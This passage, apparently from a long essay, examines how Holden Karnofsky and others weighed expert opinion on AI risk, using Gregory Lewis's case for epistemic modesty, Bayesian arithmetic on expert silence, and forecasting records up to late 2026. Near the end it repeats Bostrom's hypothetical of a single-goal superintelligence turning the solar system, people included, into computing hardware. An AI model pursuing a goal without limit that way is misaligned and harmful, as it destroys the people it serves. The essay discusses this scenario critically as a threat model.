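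This is a fair account of Karnofsky's motives, but he is easier to fault for being slow. Since 2007 he had treated the experts' silence as the most important fact about AI risk, and the easiest way to find out what it meant was to ask them. Kruel, a blogger with no staff, was doing so by email in 2011. GiveWell's first published conversations with senior computer scientists about the subject date from 2014. In Karnofsky's defence, GiveWell existed to find proven charities, and until then he had mostly looked into AI in his own time.

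### The case for deferring to experts

A year after Karnofsky gave up his old habit, Gregory Lewis, an effective altruist who worked on biological risks, wrote a strong general defence of it. *In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis 2017) argued that people should give almost no extra weight to the view they personally find most convincing, and should adopt something like an idealised consensus of experts. Lewis did not mention AI risk, but his argument applies to it directly.

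Lewis imagines two equally able people, Adam and Beatrice, who have the same information but disagree about whether a tree is an oak. Adam is 80 percent sure that it is, and Beatrice is 40 percent sure. An outsider who knew only this would say 60 percent, because there is no reason to favour either of them. Lewis argues that Adam and Beatrice should say 60 percent too, because each finds the other's judgment puzzling but has no evidence that their own is the correct one.

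If many people make independent guesses that scatter around the truth, the expected error of their average shrinks with the square root of the number of guesses, so the average of 100 guesses is about ten times as accurate as a typical single guess. Experts also know more than laymen. Lewis compares a layman's brain to a sundial and an expert's to an atomic clock, and says that someone who can read the clock gains nothing from the sundial.

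People who reject expert opinion usually argue that the experts are biased or have missed the point. Lewis replies by asking, "How are you better?" If ideology distorts economics, for instance, it probably distorts amateur economists' opinions too, and the professionals still know more. He adds that most crackpots have a story about why the mainstream rejects them. Karnofsky had made much the same complaint in 2012 about the Singularity Institute's view that its critics were less rational.

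There is also a point of consistency. If an endorsement from a leading researcher makes an argument more likely to be sound, then the absence of one must make it less likely. Otherwise a believer could expect to become more confident whatever happened. But the two effects need not be the same size, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a reader starts out thinking that the argument has a 20 percent chance of being sound. Suppose also that some leading researcher would endorse it with a probability of 50 percent if it is sound and 25 percent if it is not. Then the reader's new estimate is

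- after an endorsement: 0.2 × 0.5 / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.25) ≈ 33%
- after silence: 0.2 × 0.5 / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.75) ≈ 14%

Now suppose that researchers hardly ever comment on such things, so that the two probabilities are 10 percent and 2 percent.

- after an endorsement: 0.2 × 0.1 / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.02) ≈ 56%
- after silence: 0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.98) ≈ 19%

In the second case, a reader can consistently give Russell's agreement in 2014 great weight and the silence of 2012 almost none, but only if they think researchers seldom speak up even when an argument is sound. Someone who dismissed the silence and then counted every signature on the 2015 letter needs that belief too, and must also think that researchers were much more likely to sign if the argument was sound than if it wasn't. The letter was too mild to meet that second condition.

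### Building AI, forecasting it and judging its risks

Lewis's rule depends on choosing the right experts, which he admitted can be hard. He imagined someone in the early 1940s asking whether explosives many orders of magnitude more powerful were on the way. Specialists in explosives would probably have said no, and the physicists of the Manhattan Project would have said yes. Knowing which group to trust requires understanding that the question is more about physics than about explosives, and someone who understands that is already partway to judging the question themselves.

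AI risk has the same difficulty, because assessing it takes at least three abilities: building AI systems, forecasting when they will reach some level, and judging what they will do to society and whether people will keep control of them. In his 2021 essay *AI Timelines*, Karnofsky compared asking AI researchers when AI will transform the world to asking solar or oil companies to forecast climate change. Such people have some of the relevant knowledge, but forecasting is a different activity from building. He thought it closer to predicting an election than to academic political science, and it draws on neuroscience, economics and history as well as computer science.

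Researchers' forecasting record supports him. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Scott Alexander compared the dates that respondents to the 2016 and 2022 surveys gave for 32 achievements with what had happened by 2023. The 2016 group did well, with six achievements coming later than its median date and six earlier. The 2022 group did badly. Nine achievements came earlier than it predicted and none later, and it gave future dates for several things AI had already done. ChatGPT appeared three months after the survey closed and, according to Alexander's judges, reached five milestones that respondents had put between four and ten years away.

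Alexander suspected that people choose a number of years that sounds reasonable, whatever year it is. Between the two surveys the typical predicted date moved three years later, about half as far as it would have if people had kept giving the same number of years. If he is right, the good results of 2016 were partly luck.

Researchers' opinions still have value. GiveWell relied partly on Steinhardt's knowledge of machine learning when it wrote in 2015 that existing methods were much better at acquiring knowledge than at acquiring appropriate goals. A philosopher could not have judged that reliably. Researchers are also well placed to assess whether useful safety work is possible yet, which Ng, Littman and Wiedenbeck doubted.

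Machine-learning researchers are therefore well placed to judge the first claim, that the research is worth doing, and fairly well placed to judge the second, that people will probably build human-level AI. They can assess some of the steps in the third, which concerns the chance of catastrophe. They have no special knowledge that would settle the fourth, that the work deserves priority, because that depends partly on how it compares with other work, such as preparing for pandemics.

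Lewis's essay allows for this answer. He distinguished a surprising error by experts, which an outsider should hesitate to allege, from a surprising absence of experts. He gave the example of public health specialists, who know a great deal about smoking but usually much less about nicotine. Karnofsky was alleging an absence, which is less arrogant than alleging an error because it does not require him to be cleverer than anyone. But Lewis also warned that when one group lacks the relevant expertise, another group usually has it.

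### Whom to ask instead

The obvious substitutes are people who have studied AI risk itself and people with a good record of forecasting. The two groups disagree widely. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a Forecasting Research Institute project in which 22 people who disagreed about the danger discussed their differences. The "concerned" participants, all specialists, gave a 20 percent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The "skeptical" participants, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12 percent. The organisers chose people because they disagreed, so these numbers do not measure the typical view in either group. But they show that a donor who defers must first choose whom to defer to, and that this choice could change the answer more than a hundredfold.

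Many specialists in AI risk took up the subject because they were worried about it, so their opinions should be discounted for selection. Lewis suggests the same discount in philosophy of religion, where most specialists are theists although most philosophers are atheists. These specialists know the arguments about God best, so their theism may be a sign that the arguments for God are good, but it may also be a sign that believers are more likely to enter the field. Superforecasters earned their title on questions that resolve within months or a few years, and nobody can yet check whether their skill extends to 2100.

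Speculating about experts' motives does not help much. In the forum discussion *Tetlock on low AI xrisk*, one commenter suggested that concerned experts had an incentive to make the risk look high. Another replied that AI developers could equally gain by playing it down, so incentives explain little. Karnofsky was a skeptical outsider, then a funder of safety work, and, according to the encyclopedia entry *Holden Karnofsky*, joined Anthropic in 2025. Someone who wanted to dismiss his views could have found a motive at each stage.

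A contributor to another forum exchange, *Is there an equally high level of expert consensus*, thought that people who do technical work on AI might be the least bad group to ask, but were still a poor one. That seems about right for 2015 as well. Conference authors were at least a group that outsiders could define without knowing their opinions about AI risk, which is a good reason to poll them but not to treat their answers as settling the question.

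### What the revised rule lets through

Karnofsky drew three lessons for the next strange and important idea. He would be slower to treat missing endorsements as evidence that an argument was wrong. He would give more weight to arguments that relevant people in effective altruism took seriously. And he would need less proof to conclude that an idea had failed to catch on because nobody had engaged with it.

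Together these rules could protect almost any fringe idea that effective altruists like. If experts endorse the idea, that counts in its favour, and if they ignore it, the conclusion is that they have not engaged with it. Karnofsky (2016) wrote in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that he had become more interested in simple, logical arguments with surprising implications and "no clear flaws" that produce "reflexive dissent", but many bad arguments look like that to the people who make them.

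Karnofsky's route to the rules was also somewhat circular. One of his main reasons for trusting effective altruists more was that they had seen the importance of AI risk early, and one of his reasons for taking AI risk more seriously was that he had come to trust them more. He admitted that the changes in his thinking had driven one another. Lewis warned about this kind of double counting, in which one person's view enters the average more than once because others have already adjusted to it. Lewis also complained that effective altruists and their neighbours preach independence of mind but defer heavily to a few "thought leaders" of their own. Karnofsky's social circle had changed too, and he shared a house with Beckstead, though he thought this a relatively minor influence.

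His rules apply only to what he would investigate. He said he was still unwilling to bet on ideas he had not looked into thoroughly, so a fringe idea would take some of his time but get money only if it survived the investigation. This safeguard is weaker when the investigator already likes the idea and has friends who like it too, because he is then more likely to find that it survives. Karnofsky listed this "echo chamber" among the risks of making AI a priority, and his search for hostile researchers to talk to was a sensible precaution against it.

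Lewis offers a better test, which is that someone who thinks the experts have missed an argument should publish it. If the experts change their minds, the argument was as strong as it seemed, and if they move only a little, its author should think less of it. *Superintelligence* comes close to such a test, and so does the 2016 survey, whose respondents had just read Russell's argument. By Lewis's standard, that argument did fairly well on the third claim, since most respondents took the problem seriously, and badly on the fourth, although opinion there had moved a good deal by 2022.

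The test also shows why the new rule does not protect every idea. Lewis gives cold fusion, a supposed way of getting nuclear energy at ordinary temperatures, a probability of 1 in 100,000, partly because of the strong scientific consensus against it. Its supporters cannot say that scientists never examined it. The rule is loosest for ideas that experts have never examined, and some of those contain errors an expert could find in an afternoon.

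Karnofsky answered the general worry in 2021 by responding to an imagined skeptic who found the whole discussion small, uniform and insular and wanted to wait for a mature field with hundreds or thousands of experts. He agreed that it was insular but argued against waiting, because the field might not mature in time. He thought taking the idea seriously in public was the likeliest way to draw out anyone with a fatal objection. He also could not see how a true idea would ever win acceptance if everyone ignored ideas without a consensus behind them. He was willing to accept some risk of deluding himself "in exchange for doing the right thing when it counts most".

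The second of these reasons is the most persuasive, because it suits a critic as well as a believer. His team had written up its arguments in technical reports and paid outside specialists to review them, which is close to what Lewis recommends. The third is weaker than it sounds. Lewis separates what people think on their own reading of the evidence from what they think after allowing for everyone else's views, so a scientist can work on an unpopular idea while admitting that it is probably wrong. A reader who commented on the forum copy of *In defence of epistemic modesty* made a related point by simulating people guessing a cow's weight in turn. The more each guess relied on the average so far, the more slowly the crowd approached the right weight. So a community needs some members who report their own reading of the evidence.

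Philanthropists have a further reason not to wait for consensus. Coefficient Giving argues that an idea backed by strong evidence and expert agreement probably has plenty of funding already. In an earlier statement of this approach, which it called hits-based giving, Open Philanthropy said it would sometimes bet on ideas that "contradict some expert opinion". This is a good argument about where a large funder can add most, but it isn't evidence that a particular neglected idea is true. A small donor without research staff is also in a different position. Karnofsky accepted this, and in 2016 he still thought it "highly defensible" for people with little time to keep to something like his old standards and give to proven charities.

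### The polls' dates and the AI of late 2026

By December 2026, few of the experts' dates for human-level AI had come due. Respondents gave even odds of HLMI by 2040 in Müller and Bostrom's survey, by 2061 in the 2016 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 survey. HLMI in the original sense had not arrived, because many professions involve physical work that machines could not yet do as well as people. None of the 80 Fellows who answered Etzioni in March 2016 expected superintelligence within ten years. They were right about that period, the only one he asked about that had ended.

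The dates for specific achievements are more revealing. The table compares some of the dates in Alexander's article with what happened. His own grading ended in 2023.

| Achievement | Median date given in 2016 | Median date given in 2022 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple Python programs, such as a sorting algorithm | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
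| Write an essay for a high-school history class | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Beat the best players of the game *Angry Birds* | 2020 | 2024 | not by 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | 2021–22 | 2027 | not by 2023 |
| Prove new theorems fit for the top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 | by 2026 |

Researchers were too optimistic about *Angry Birds* and laundry, and far too pessimistic about mathematics. The last row understates AI's progress, because in November 2026 AI produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members are worried about AI risk, wrote that month in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI had a 35 to 65 percent chance of beating top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If that is right, even the 2023 survey's date was about twenty years too late.

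All this strongly supports the second claim. Brooks's estimate of "centuries" and the answer "never", which a quarter of Etzioni's Fellows chose, are now hard to defend. But the evidence does not show that the donors who stopped deferring were better forecasters. In 2021 Karnofsky estimated about a 50 percent chance of transformative AI by 2060, and remarked that this was not far from what AI researchers seemed to predict.

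Faster progress is much weaker evidence for the third claim, because the polls asked how bad the outcome would be *if* people built such machines. The chance of a catastrophe by 2100 is roughly

(chance that someone builds human-level AI by 2100) × (chance of catastrophe if they do).

News about progress mostly changes the first factor, the probability that human-level AI is built this century, which cannot go above 1. The skeptics in the adversarial collaboration gave an estimate of 0.12 percent. If they had thought human-level AI only 50 percent likely this century, becoming certain of it would raise their estimate to 0.24 percent. For that change alone to raise it to the other side's 20 percent, they would have to have started with a 0.6 percent chance that anyone would build it. So most of a gap that size has to come from the second factor, disagreement about what the machines will do.

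Timing does explain part of the dispute. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports that some skeptics thought there was a real chance of an AI catastrophe within the next 1,000 years. Faster progress may mean that the danger they already acknowledge arrives this century. It could also raise the second factor by leaving less time to prepare.

One of Bostrom's examples, which GiveWell repeated in 2015, shows the difference between the two claims. He imagined an AI whose sole final goal is to evaluate the Riemann hypothesis, and which converts the solar system into computing hardware to do so, including the atoms of the people who once cared about the answer. AI has now helped to prove the hypothesis without causing such a catastrophe. This neither refutes Bostrom nor offers much reassurance, because his example was a superintelligence that pursues one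 goal without limit, and nobody has built one. The proof does show that machines can do mathematics that people could not, which was the part of his argument that many researchers had thought was decades or centuries away.

Progress bears more directly on the fourth claim, that the work deserves priority now. In 2015 GiveWell thought the largest risks were probably at least a couple of decades off, and it saw a substantial chance that others would do the most important work nearer the time, making early efforts redundant. Ng and Wiedenbeck had gone further and doubted that anyone could do useful work so early. These objections were reasonable when human-level AI seemed half a century away and nobody knew what it would look like. They are much weaker now that researchers can study very capable systems directly, even for someone who still puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent.
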